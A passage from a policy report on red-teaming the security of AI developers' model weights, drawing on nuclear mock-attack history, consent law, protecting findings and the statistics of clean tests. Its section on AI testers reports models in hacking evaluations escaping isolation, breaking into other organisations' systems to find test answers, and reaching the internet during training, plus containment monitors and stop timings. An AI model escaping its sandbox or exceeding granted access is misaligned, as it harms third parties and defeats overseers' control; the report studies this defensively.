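| | In-house staff | Commercial firm | Body shared by developers | Government team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Strong on the developer's own systems, often weak on buildings | Strong on networks; fewer firms can also test buildings and staff | Can pool rare specialists | Best able to imitate a state |
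| Knowledge of the site | High | Low at first | Grows with each visit | Low at first |
| Independence | Low, since testers and defenders share an employer | Depends on its other contracts and its hopes of repeat work | Members all benefit from good results | High, though the state has interests of its own |
| Secrecy | Findings stay in the company | Findings leave the company under contract | Rivals may learn of weaknesses | Strong protection, but the state learns the weaknesses |
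| Legal power | What the developer and other owners can authorise | The same | The same | Access to secret intelligence, and any further powers the law grants |

OpenAI's contract with SpecterOps is an example of the commercial model. No AI developer is known to use a shared body or a government team to test its buildings, networks and staff together, so the best evidence on those two models comes from nuclear power.

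The NRC's *Options for a Long-Term Alternative* (2019) compares three possible employers for the mock attackers who test American nuclear plants: the industry itself, an independent contractor, and a West Virginia National Guard battalion that specialises in protecting infrastructure. The NRC's staff judged that all three could supply a credible team. They thought the National Guard carried the least risk of a conflict of interest and the industry the most. On limited information, they also thought the National Guard would probably cost least.

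The staff recommended that the industry manage the teams anyway. It already had working teams, whereas a contractor would have needed 14 to 17 months to hire and train one, and the National Guard would have needed 10 to 13 months. The staff also gave extra weight to what the attackers learn. A mock attacker serves for 18 to 24 months, studies ways to defeat many plants' defences, and then usually goes back to guarding a plant. Under the industry's management, plants keep that knowledge and can use it to improve. Some of the staff disagreed and preferred the National Guard, partly because it would have removed the conflict of interest altogether.

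AI developers have less reason to want this rotation, because an engineer who came back from testing a competitor would know how to reach that competitor's most valuable asset. A shared AI team should therefore employ its own permanent staff, although its members would lose the benefit that persuaded the NRC.

Shared teams can also break up. The energy companies Entergy and NextEra left the nuclear industry's trade body in February 2018 and could not agree on terms for continuing to use its mock attackers, so they formed their own team. Under their first proposal, employees would have attacked their own company's plants, so a successful attack would have harmed their employer. The NRC approved the team only with closer supervision, for which it billed the two companies an extra $455,296 in 2018. By 2019 the NRC was satisfied with the team's performance and had seen no sign of an actual conflict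 of interest.

### The 2004 dispute over the mock attackers

In the 1990s, the guards who played the attackers sometimes worked at the plant they were attacking. After the September 2001 attacks, NRC staff looked for a better team. The industry disliked the idea of a single permanent team because it feared the attackers would become more capable than the threat that plants were required to be able to defeat. In December 2003 the commissioners still decided that the industry should choose and train a common pool of attackers. The staff had advised against an NRC team, which would have meant recruiting 40 people and missing the October 2004 deadline.

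In June 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, gave the contract to Wackenhut, which guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants. POGO complained to the NRC's chairman of a "blatant conflict of interest". Wells (2004), in *Preliminary Observations on Efforts to Improve Security at Nuclear Power Plants*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the relationship raised questions about the attackers' independence. The NRC answered that its commissioners had considered the issue before letting the industry use its own employees, and had ordered a separation between Wackenhut's attackers and its guards.

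NEI promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive and no longer to the head of the guard business. It also promised that the team would include guards from plants Wackenhut did not protect, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. About a third of the attackers did come from other companies.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded in 2006 that these were reasonable steps, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation or rule out that plans had passed between the two sides. The promises were also voluntary, so the NRC could not enforce them. NEI's security director admitted that he could check the team's membership but had to rely on the chief executive's word for who reported to whom. The investigators also criticised the NRC for giving its exercise schedule to people long before they needed it, but found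 that its inspectors appeared able to spot a rigged exercise.

The conflict could also have worked in the opposite direction. One NRC manager asked whether Wackenhut might attack its competitors' plants harder than its own. That would have made rival guards look bad and helped Wackenhut win their contracts.

The commissioners had also voted without knowing all their options. In June 2003 the Department of Energy had offered in writing to supply both attackers and controllers, but the NRC's staff left the offer out of the paper they sent to the commissioners. The staff member responsible told investigators that he had mentioned the department in a briefing, but not its written offer. The chairman and two commissioners did not recall hearing of any offer. Accepting it might not have ended the dispute, because the department would probably have hired a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no power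 plants but did guard Y-12, the site of the leaked test plans.

By 2019 the NRC's staff had seen no indication of an actual conflict of interest in 15 years of exercises with NEI's team. This is reassuring but hard to interpret, because an attacker who holds back slightly looks much like one who performs poorly that day. The record suggests that an industry team can produce credible tests if a regulator writes the scenarios, watches the attackers train and judges the result. It is much weaker evidence that an industry can test itself credibly without that supervision.

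### The NRC's decision of April 2026

The NRC is now withdrawing from much of that supervisory role. In July 2025, two months after the president's order on regulatory burdens, NEI asked it to end NRC-led exercises. The NRC staff's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) proposed a milder change. The NRC would have kept running the exercises, with two in each three-yearly inspection, but operators could have chosen to write the detailed scenarios. The NRC would still have picked the targets and the broad line of attack, and approved the final plan.

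The commissioners went further in April. The NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) accepts a larger role for operators but keeps the number of NRC-led exercises at one per inspection. When the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop leading exercises and instead observe a single exercise run by the operator. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028.

The staff had several reasons for giving operators more to do. Plants already write the scenarios for their emergency drills, and the NRC checks them. Operators might explore conditions that inspectors had not thought to test, and inspectors would spend less time on planning. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News (*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026) that operators' knowledge of their own plants would make the scenarios more realistic, and that the NRC would still choose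 the target.

The NRC will also stop rating exercises as effective or ineffective. Its staff argued that simulations and pauses can distort the outcome, and that the ratings had led to a "win or lose" attitude and disputes over scenarios. Without ratings, plants might be more willing to learn from a defeat. Losing an exercise will no longer be a violation in itself, but operators must still correct the weaknesses it reveals, and inspectors will review the corrections. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says that the wider changes to security inspections preserve the inspections' goals while using about half the resources.

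The staff also listed as drawbacks that scenario quality could vary from plant to plant, and that people might doubt the independence of a test the operator had helped design, or conclude that operators were less accountable for their failures. The staff raised these concerns about a plan under which the NRC would still have led every exercise.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares future mock attacks to professional wrestling, because plant managers and staff will run them while the NRC looks on. It argues that this creates an unacceptable potential for conflicts of interest and breaks the law that Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks. Lyman, who wrote the statement, says that the NRC cancelled its mock attacks in 1998, after many plants had lost, and revived them only when dissenting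 staff went to the press. The NRC was then on course to let plants test themselves, until the September 2001 attacks made that politically impossible. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the exercises, had called the industry's plan a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping" of whatever the industry decided it could afford.

Lyman also objects that the commissioners chose an option the staff never offered them, and the February paper confirms this. The staff wanted two NRC-led exercises because a single one can end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. The commissioners chose one exercise, led by the operator.

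The legal argument is less clear-cut. The law requires the NRC to "conduct security evaluations" at least every three years, including mock attacks, and to mitigate conflicts of interest as it considers necessary. The NRC could argue that watching and judging an operator's exercise counts as conducting an evaluation. The duty to mitigate conflicts may be harder to satisfy. The NRC currently relies on an independent team of attackers, standard laser equipment that it provides, and scenarios that it writes itself, and none of these safeguards applies when it observes an operator's own exercise.

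The plan due in 2028 could restore some of these safeguards, and the commissioners have told the staff to look for unintended consequences of giving up the NRC's equipment and attackers. They also want the NRC to respond promptly if plants' performance declines. But the exercise ratings were one of the clearest ways to detect a decline, so the NRC will have to find another. In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to justify its wider programme of changes, citing their possible effects on security and independent oversight.

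Groom is probably right that operators can write more realistic scenarios, and they may learn more from a defeat if they no longer fear a bad rating. These are good reasons to involve operators in planning, but they don't require the NRC to stop leading the exercises. The NRC's own staff had found a way to get most of the benefits while keeping the agency in charge.

AI developers already have more control over their tests than nuclear operators will have after 2028, because no regulator oversees them. Corran could give up some of that control by letting an outsider choose one scenario and having the testers send their full report to a board member who does not manage security. It should also ask whether any bidder has ties to the firm that guards its landlord's data centre.

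### Nevo's proposal for government testers

Sella Nevo thinks commercial testers cannot reproduce the most capable attackers. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes that the US government hold "live-fire" exercises every three months against strategically important AI systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead them. The testers would combine physical intrusion, deception and previously unknown software flaws, and would use insiders' credentials to see whether the defences could stop a rogue employee. Developers would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly.

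His case for government involvement is partly economic. A developer bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen or sabotaged model could cause, and if it spends heavily on security, it may fall behind competitors that do not. Without government involvement, companies will therefore buy less security than the public needs. By the same reasoning, they will probably buy tests that are too easy.

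Quarterly exercises would be demanding. DORA requires tests to last at least 12 weeks, so four tests of that length a year would leave at most four weeks for everything else, including repairs. Nevo's exercises would have to be shorter or each cover only part of a site. With five developers, the agencies would run 20 exercises a year, compared with the 18 inspections in 2025 in which the NRC staged mock attacks.

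The agencies may also be unwilling. Before its 2019 comparison, the NRC considered using mock attackers from the Department of Energy, two parts of the Department of Defense and the National Guard, but only its contacts in West Virginia expressed interest. Years earlier, an NRC official had told the inspector general's investigators that a Pentagon team was unlikely because of legal restrictions on using military personnel for civilian purposes. The CIA faces a further difficulty in the United States because the law gives it no police powers or internal security functions. Congress might have to define what each agency could do on a private company's premises.

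A more basic objection is that the testers would learn how to break into the companies that build the most powerful AI. The same agencies collect intelligence and may be the developers' customers. An agency might want to keep a software flaw secret for its own operations, but the developer needs to know about it immediately. A developer might also fear that officials would use what they learned against it in a dispute over regulation or a contract. Nevo's essay does not address these conflicts. A government could reduce them by having a separate authority approve each test and receive the report, and by forbidding the agencies from keeping their access or using the findings for any other purpose.

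Many of the engineers who would have to repair a weakness are not American citizens and generally cannot get a US security clearance, so they could not read the agencies' findings if those were classified. Nevo suggests faster clearances for key people in the industry, but this would help only those who are eligible. The testers could instead write a separate, unclassified list of repairs that leaves out the methods they used.

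His plan would also leave out much of the world's AI industry. Google DeepMind is based in London and Mistral is French, and Britain and France are unlikely to let the CIA test a site on their territory without closely controlling the test. Each government could use its own agencies, but smaller countries may not have enough specialists. Allied governments could share testers if they were willing to show one another how well their companies protect their models.

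These objections don't make commercial testers any better at imitating a leading state, so they seem to be reasons to reserve government teams for the few sites that need protection from such a state and to use commercial teams elsewhere. Governments could still help the commercial teams by giving them intelligence about attackers, as Nevo also recommends.

### The American and British AI institutes

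The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute already test companies' AI systems, mainly for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI said CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and the British institute had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic has also given both institutes access to test the filters on its models.

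This work shows that developers will let government testers examine sensitive systems, and that the institutes employ people who understand AI. But the tests the companies described concerned models and products rather than the security of weights. The institutes could more easily supply the AI expertise that a red team lacks than lead the team. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Protective Security Authority have complementary knowledge of networks, buildings and staff.

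Nevo would have CAISI help study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and support developers in controlling access to weights. Either CAISI or CISA would maintain test sites where specialists could try to break into AI hardware. They could do things to equipment there that no developer would allow on machines holding real weights.

### Matching the team to the security level

RAND does not specify who should employ the testers at the top levels. The table extends RAND's recommendations using the evidence from finance and nuclear power. At each level, the developer should continue the tests from all lower levels.

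| Level | Who should lead the main test | Who else should take part | Who should approve the scope and read the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | In-house staff | Nobody else is essential | A manager who does not run the defences |
| SL2 | A commercial penetration-testing firm | In-house staff, between outside tests | A senior executive outside the security department |
| SL3 | A commercial red team with physical, network and insider-risk specialists | An AI engineer lent by the developer; a separate safety controller | A board member who does not manage security, with advice from an outside expert |
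| SL4 | A commercial team of specially vetted specialists with no other work for the developer or its landlord | Government intelligence staff, to advise on scenarios; experts from an AI institute | An outside body, or a public authority where one exists |
| SL5 | A government team from the country where the site is | The developer's engineers; vetted commercial specialists for tests of single components | A public authority separate from the agency that supplies the testers |

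## Authorising the red team and protecting what it learns

Much of what a red team does would be a crime without permission. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, for example, people who enter a computer system commit an offence unless they control access to it or have consent from someone who does. Corran therefore has to work out who can consent for each door and system on its scope sheet before testing begins. It also has to protect itself from the testers, who may finish the job knowing how to steal its weights.

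### Who can give consent

A tenant can usually authorise testers to enter its own rooms, but not to go through doors that belong to the landlord. Similarly, a company that rents cloud computers can authorise an attack on its own accounts, but not on the underlying machines, which it shares with other customers.

| Place or system | Who normally has to consent | What Corran could easily overlook |
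|---|---|---|
| City office | Corran for its own rooms; the building's owner for the lobby, lifts and shared doors | Neighbouring tenants who might call the police |
| Leased data-centre hall | Corran for its own equipment; the landlord for the entrances, cameras and gate | The company that employs the guards |
| Corran's network | Corran | Equipment on the network that belongs to a supplier |
| Cloud accounts | Corran for the accounts; the cloud company for everything beneath them | The cloud company's own rules on customers' tests |
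| Suppliers' systems and staff | Each supplier | Subcontractors |
| Corran's employees | Corran, within the employment and privacy law of each country | Duties to consult staff representatives |

A signature means little if the signer has no authority to act for the owner. A data-centre manager, for example, may sign a form without the power to waive the landlord's rights. Corran should ask each organisation to confirm in writing who may sign on its behalf, and should get both signatures where two bodies have a claim to the same building.

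### The arrests at an Iowa courthouse

In September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm at the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, during a night-time test. They worked for Coalfire Labs, a security company, and carried written authorisation from the Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts (Goodin, *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security*, 2026). The two men say in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) that the agreement allowed physical tests at five locations.

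The first police to arrive accepted this. According to *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), six officers told the testers they were free to go. Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, had the testers arrested. He argued that the courthouse belonged to the county, so the state had no power to authorise a break-in. The Judicial Branch, which was the testers' client, cast further doubt on their permission by stating publicly that it had not expected the test to include forced entry.

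Prosecutors charged both men with burglary and possession of burglary tools, later reduced the charges to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. Security Today's *Security Testers Charged With Breaking Into Iowa Courthouses Cleared* (2020) attributed the incident to miscommunication between the Judicial Branch and local police. The testers sued, and in January 2026, more than six years after the arrests, the county and the sheriff agreed to pay them $600,000.

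DeMercurio and Wynn say the settlement confirms that the work was authorised. But a settlement only ends a lawsuit, so it does not establish whether the state could consent on the county's behalf. Corran could face the same dispute at its leased hall if the landlord's head office approved a test but the site's guards, who work for someone else, did not know about it. In Iowa, talking to the sheriff beforehand would probably have revealed the disagreement before it did any harm.

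### The rules of engagement and the control team

Corran writes its rules of engagement so that testers can follow them at two in the morning. The rules should list each tester and address, the permitted hours, the allowed and forbidden methods, the access Corran has lent, and the people who can halt the test. They should state plainly anything that might alarm a police officer. For example, "The testers may enter the building at night without a key" leaves less room for argument than "physical assessment". If a contract and a later letter both describe the test, the rules should specify which one prevails.

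The control team enforces these rules. It receives the testers' reports, grants any extra access and decides whether the test can continue. It also has to tell the test from a real attack. When an analyst reports an intruder, the control team compares the report with the testers' log. If the two don't match, it stops the test and lets the defenders treat the intruder as real.

Someone has to be available to do this at any hour. If Corran's four control-team members split a twelve-week test evenly, each would be on call for the equivalent of three weeks around the clock. The member from the landlord's staff may not be able to judge a network alarm, and Corran's own members may not know the guards' routines. In practice the team therefore needs deputies, though each one is another person who could leak the secret.

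A dishonest member of the control team could also steal a copy of a file and tell the analysts that the alarm was part of the exercise. Corran can prevent this by requiring two members of the team to agree before anyone dismisses an alarm as a test.

### Police, guards and stopping the test

Each tester should carry a letter that explains the test and gives telephone numbers for the control team. A real burglar could forge such a letter, so a careful officer will ignore the numbers on it and check another way. Corran should therefore give the police a contact in advance, through a senior officer who can brief whoever is on duty. More people will then know about the test, and word may reach the guards, but avoiding an armed confrontation matters more than a slight loss of surprise.

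Nobody should try to surprise armed guards. A developer that employs them could announce tests of the entrances they protect, as the NRC announces its mock assaults, and test the network and helpdesk without warning. At any site, testers should stop, show their hands and identify themselves as soon as someone challenges them, unless the rules allow them to give unarmed staff a brief cover story.

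Any member of the control team should be able to stop the test without giving a reason, because a person who has to justify the decision may wait too long. The whole team should have to agree before the test restarts. Corran should rehearse the stop call before the first day and check that it reaches a tester inside a building with poor reception.

Insurance covers some of the remaining risks. DORA requires cover against misconduct and negligence, which is a reasonable minimum. Corran could add cover for injury, damage to the landlord's equipment and legal defence. The Iowa testers waited more than six years for compensation, so testers will reasonably ask who would pay their lawyers in the meantime. They would need the policy most if an owner later disputed the consent, so Corran should check whether it would still apply then.

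### Why the team is itself a risk

Before a test, knowledge of Corran's weaknesses is scattered among its staff and suppliers, and much of it is guesswork. After a successful test, a few people know a complete route to the weights and know that it works. A foreign intelligence service might find it easier to steal the findings from those people than to repeat their work.

In December 2020, FireEye, a well-known American security company, announced that a state-backed attacker had stolen the software tools its red teams used to test customers. The attacker had entered through a tampered update to SolarWinds network software, which thousands of organisations used. The American government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds campaign. FireEye's staff noticed the intrusion after someone registered an unfamiliar device to an employee's account.

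FireEye limited the damage by publishing more than 300 countermeasures so that other organisations could detect or block the tools. None of the tools relied on a previously unknown software flaw, and the company said at the time that it had seen no sign of anyone using them. Corran could not do the same if a thief stole its test report, because publishing the contents would help other thieves. It could make the report useless only by repairing the weaknesses the report describes, which may take months if the repair involves a wall or a lease. The case also shows that a team skilled at attacking others may still fail to protect its own files.

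### Safeguards for testers and findings

Vetting the testers as strictly as staff comes first, but it cannot make anyone certain of a person's honesty, so the number of people who know the whole route matters too. Suppose ten testers, four control-team members and six readers of the report all know it. With Nevo's illustrative figure of 98 per cent confidence in each person, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is

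1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33 per cent.

If only five people know it, the chance falls to about 10 per cent.

Corran can get closer to five by splitting the knowledge so that the physical testers learn about doors, the network testers learn about systems, and only the lead and a few others see how the two fit together. Linked tests suit this arrangement because the physical testers need to know only that an alarm is off, not how their colleagues could disable it. However, testers who cannot see each other's work may miss a combination that a real gang would spot. They also have to share more in a continuous live exercise.

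The SL5 draft requires escorts for most staff in protected areas, and they are useful closest to the weights. But an escort would give away a covert test, so Corran could end the covert part at the door of the protected room and have testers examine the area beyond it openly, with a staff escort.

Secure rooms can protect both the models and the findings. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish propose them for outside auditors, who need deep access to a model to do good work. Auditors would hand over their phones and belongings, work inside a shielded room, and leave with no paper or storage device. A cheaper version is a stripped-down laptop with a screen and keyboard but no way to plug in a drive or printer. They cite the January 2024 leak of a Mistral model, reportedly through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. They acknowledge that this company was a business partner,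 not an auditor, and they leave the costs of their proposal for later work.

A red team needs less access to the weights than an auditor does, because its target is a stand-in for them. It still needs somewhere to write and store its findings. A secure room protects findings less well than it protects weights, because a tester could remember the route to the weights after reading it once, whereas nobody can memorise terabytes of data. Keeping the full report in the room still prevents a thief from copying it, with its diagrams and passwords, from a laptop in a hotel.

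The control team should also keep a complete log of the testers' actions, which the testers cannot edit. The log helps the team tell real intruders from testers, and shows afterwards whether a tester opened something without reporting it. The team can also use it as a checklist for cleaning up. Such a log might have exposed the leftover access that CISA's testers once used.

DORA requires firms' contracts with outside testers to ensure that nothing done with the results creates a risk, from the first draft to the destruction of the last copy. For Corran, this could mean one encrypted store, numbered copies of the full report, and a separate repair list for each organisation, so that the landlord learns about its faulty door but not about Corran's accounts. The testers would destroy their own copies once Corran had accepted the report. Corran would keep the description of the route until somebody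 had confirmed that the route no longer worked, because nobody could check the repair without it.

The contract should also limit what the testers may publish. Corran could safely announce who ran the test, when, and what it covered, as Anthropic did for METR's test of its agent monitoring. Security companies like to present their best work at conferences, so the contract should require Corran's consent for any other account of the test, even one that doesn't name Corran. Few companies hold such weights, and readers might guess which one it was. But these limits should never stop a tester from telling Corran's board that managers are ignoring a serious weakness.

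### When the tester is an AI model

One of the largest gaps in the schemes that banks use is the years between tests, which automated testers could fill. An AI agent can probe a network every night, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to have models test the company's internal barriers continuously. But an agent may go far beyond the limits of its assignment, as OpenAI learned in July 2026.

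OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards on several models to measure how well they could hack. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. No person told the models to do it, and OpenAI (2026) concluded that they were looking for the answers to their test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another service.

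OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop them. The table draws on the Axios report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had | The leaders who later handled the July response did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted on-call staff | They decided that the evaluation could continue |
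| 5 July | OpenAI's security team opened an incident after an internal service failed | The team repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face detected the intruder | It contained the attack and announced it publicly, without yet knowing the source |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluations, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |
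| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert that ended the episode. As in the Canada-US exercise, one group had a warning that another needed. OpenAI also had monitors that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved the monitors with hindsight from the incident.

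According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face tried to use a leading developer's model to defend itself against the intruder, but the model's safeguards against hacking interfered, so Hugging Face switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A developer that expects its analysts to use AI in an emergency should check beforehand that the model's safeguards won't block their work.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation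 incidents involving AI models* (2026). Two of the three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the earliest incident dated from April and that Anthropic suspended all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A human team with that failure rate would be extremely reliable, since it might carry out only a few dozen tests in a career. Automated testers run so many times that even a very rare failure will happen. The cause here was an ordinary misunderstanding between the two sides about whether the connection was open. Someone should have been required to check the connection and sign off on its status.

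### OpenAI's containment rules

After the July breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and had the security company CrowdStrike help check its findings. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour separately. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer, isolated its research systems more strictly and extended its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also made clear who could stop a run, and responders who receive a top-priority alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

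On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training found limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

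OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November, sets out the rules that followed. A summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) gives the main ones:

- Training of the most advanced models takes place without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation.
- OpenAI monitors everything these models do during research, and a run stops automatically if a model reaches the internet.
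- Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps.
- A model must pass a safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work, and another before the public can.

The company has also built a central stop system, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself breaks down. A thief copying a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second would get less than 2 per cent of it in 35 seconds, and could copy the whole model four times in two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds begin only once someone decides to act, and nine-tenths of the model could leave in the half hour that responders have to rule out a false alarm. Stopping a model's output might also not interrupt a transfer that the model had already started on another machine. The SL5 draft's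 physical limit on outgoing data would work without anyone deciding to act.

These rules are far more specific than anything OpenAI had published about containment before the summer, and the September failure suggests that the company tests its repairs against real events. The rules' main weakness is that OpenAI writes them, runs the tests and judges the results. If it uses one model to test the confinement of a similar one, both may overlook the same gap, and a model that finds a way out might not report it. Human testers should therefore also check some of the barriers that models test.

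Corran could treat an automated tester much like a human one. It would let the tester work only on systems whose owners have agreed to automated testing, keep it away from the real weights, and log everything it does. At least one person with the power to disconnect the tester would watch it. Corran would run the first test on a replica with no outside connection.

### Documents to have before the test starts

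In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also says it wants a written safety argument before major training runs begin or continue. The Chinese journalist 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a colleague must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. A red-team test should face the same scrutiny, so the checklist below includes a written objection.

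| Document | What it must settle | Who signs or approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope sheet | The adversary, targets, exclusions and lent access | Someone who does not run the defences |
| Owners' consents | Permission for each building, network and supplier, with proof of the signatory's authority | Every owner, and any other body with a claim |
| Legal advice | Limits on entry, deception and monitoring in each country | A lawyer qualified there |
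| Rules of engagement | Names, places, hours, methods and limits | Corran, the testers' employer and the landlord |
| Control-team rota | Who is on call, who can stop the test and how it restarts | The head of the control team |
| Record of the stop rehearsal | Proof that a stop order reaches every tester | The head of the control team |
| Police and guard plan | Whom Corran has told, and how they can verify a tester's identity | A senior police contact and the guards' employer |
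| Testers' letters | Proof of permission to carry on site | Corran and the building's owner |
| Safety plan | Hazards, first aid and the role of controllers | The safety controller |
| Insurance certificates | Cover for injury, damage, misconduct and legal defence | The insurers |
| Vetting and confidentiality records | Who may learn which part of the route | Corran's personnel security officer |
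| Findings plan | Storage, copies, cleaning up, destruction and publication | Corran and the testers' employer |
| Isolation certificate, for automated testers | Proof that somebody has checked every outside connection | An engineer who did not build the test environment |
| Written objection and reply | The best reasons to delay or change the test, and Corran's answer | A colleague outside the project, then a board member |

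## Reading the results and acting on them

Suppose Corran's red team works for twelve weeks and never reaches the stand-in file. That result supports a much weaker conclusion than that the weights are safe. If the team had reached the file, Corran's board would know that at least one route to the weights existed. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, calls this an inherent asymmetry in computer security, because observation can show that a system is insecure but can't establish that an arbitrary system is secure.

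A successful attack proves only that the route worked once, with the access the testers had at the time. It doesn't show how often the route would work, because a team with a one-in-twenty chance will sometimes succeed on its first attempt. That rate would be important to most companies, but it matters less to one that could never get its weights back once they're stolen, because a route that works one time in twenty is still worth closing.

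### What a run of clean tests proves

Let p be the chance that the red team succeeds in any one test. If n tests are independent and p stays the same, the chance that the team fails every time is (1 − p)^n. The usual way to find the highest plausible value of p is to set this chance at 5 per cent and solve:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial has a particular side effect, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same formula for that case. The table shows the result for different numbers of clean tests, and how long those tests would take at the three-year interval normal for European banks and at the quarterly pace Nevo proposes.

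| Clean tests in a row | 95% upper bound on the chance of a breach | Time from first to last, one every three years | Time from first to last, four a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 6 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 26% | 27 years | 2¼ years |
| 59 | Just under 5% | 174 years | 14½ years |
| 299 | 1% | 894 years | 74½ years |

After three clean tests, Corran still could not rule out that a similar team would succeed more than half the time. The upper bound on the team's chance of success also applies only to a single attempt. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^10).

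The "95 per cent" means that if the true chance of a breach were above the bound, this many tests in a row without a breach would happen less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that the site is 95 per cent likely to be secure.

### Why real tests prove less than the formula suggests

Real tests are rarely independent. Corran would probably hire the same testers again, and they would likely miss the same things in the second year as in the first. Ten clean tests by one team may therefore prove little more than one clean test would, for the same reason that several layers of defence can fail together.

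Thieves also don't choose routes at random. Suppose one of twenty possible routes to the weights is open. If testers pick a route at random for each of ten tests, each test has a 5 per cent chance of finding the open one, and there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten miss it. A thief who learns from an employee which route is open will succeed on the first attempt.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that leak information. The bound applies to the average risk across the kinds of input tested, not to the risk from the worst input. In one example with 4,096 possible prompts, a sample with no leaks was still compatible with 47 leaking prompts. Good testers search for the weakest point instead of sampling at random, which makes the test more realistic. But each attempt then depends on what they learned from the last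 one, so the formula no longer applies.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) shows that repeated testing and repair will eventually remove every weakness if the set of possible attacks is finite and fixed, and testers always have some chance of finding each remaining weakness. Suppose Corran has 20 weaknesses, and each test has a 20 per cent chance of finding any given one. The chance that at least one survives t tests is at most 20 × 0.8^t, which falls below 5 per cent only after 27 tests. By then Corran would have changed its buildings, network and staff many times, and each change could have added new weaknesses.

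A clean result is stronger evidence that a site is secure if the red team beats weak sites much more often than strong ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this effect for tests of AI models, and the same reasoning applies to buildings and networks. Suppose a red team beats 90 per cent of weak sites and 10 per cent of strong ones, and Corran initially thinks its site is equally likely to be weak or strong. A clean result reduces the chance that the site is weak from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. If the team instead beats 85 per cent of strong sites, a clean result reduces that chance only to 40 per cent.

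Nobody has measured these rates for AI facilities. Corran can still ask bidders how often they have succeeded at comparable sites. It should put little trust in a clean result from a team that seldom succeeds.

The formula is most useful for small tests that Corran can repeat cheaply under similar conditions. Corran could not run 59 full-spectrum tests, but it could afford to make 59 improper requests to the helpdesk, spread over different employees and months. If staff refused all of them, Corran could reasonably say that requests of that kind succeed less than 5 per cent of the time.

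### What to record besides win or loss

A bare win or loss wastes most of what a twelve-week test can teach. The following record uses invented results for Corran's three objectives.

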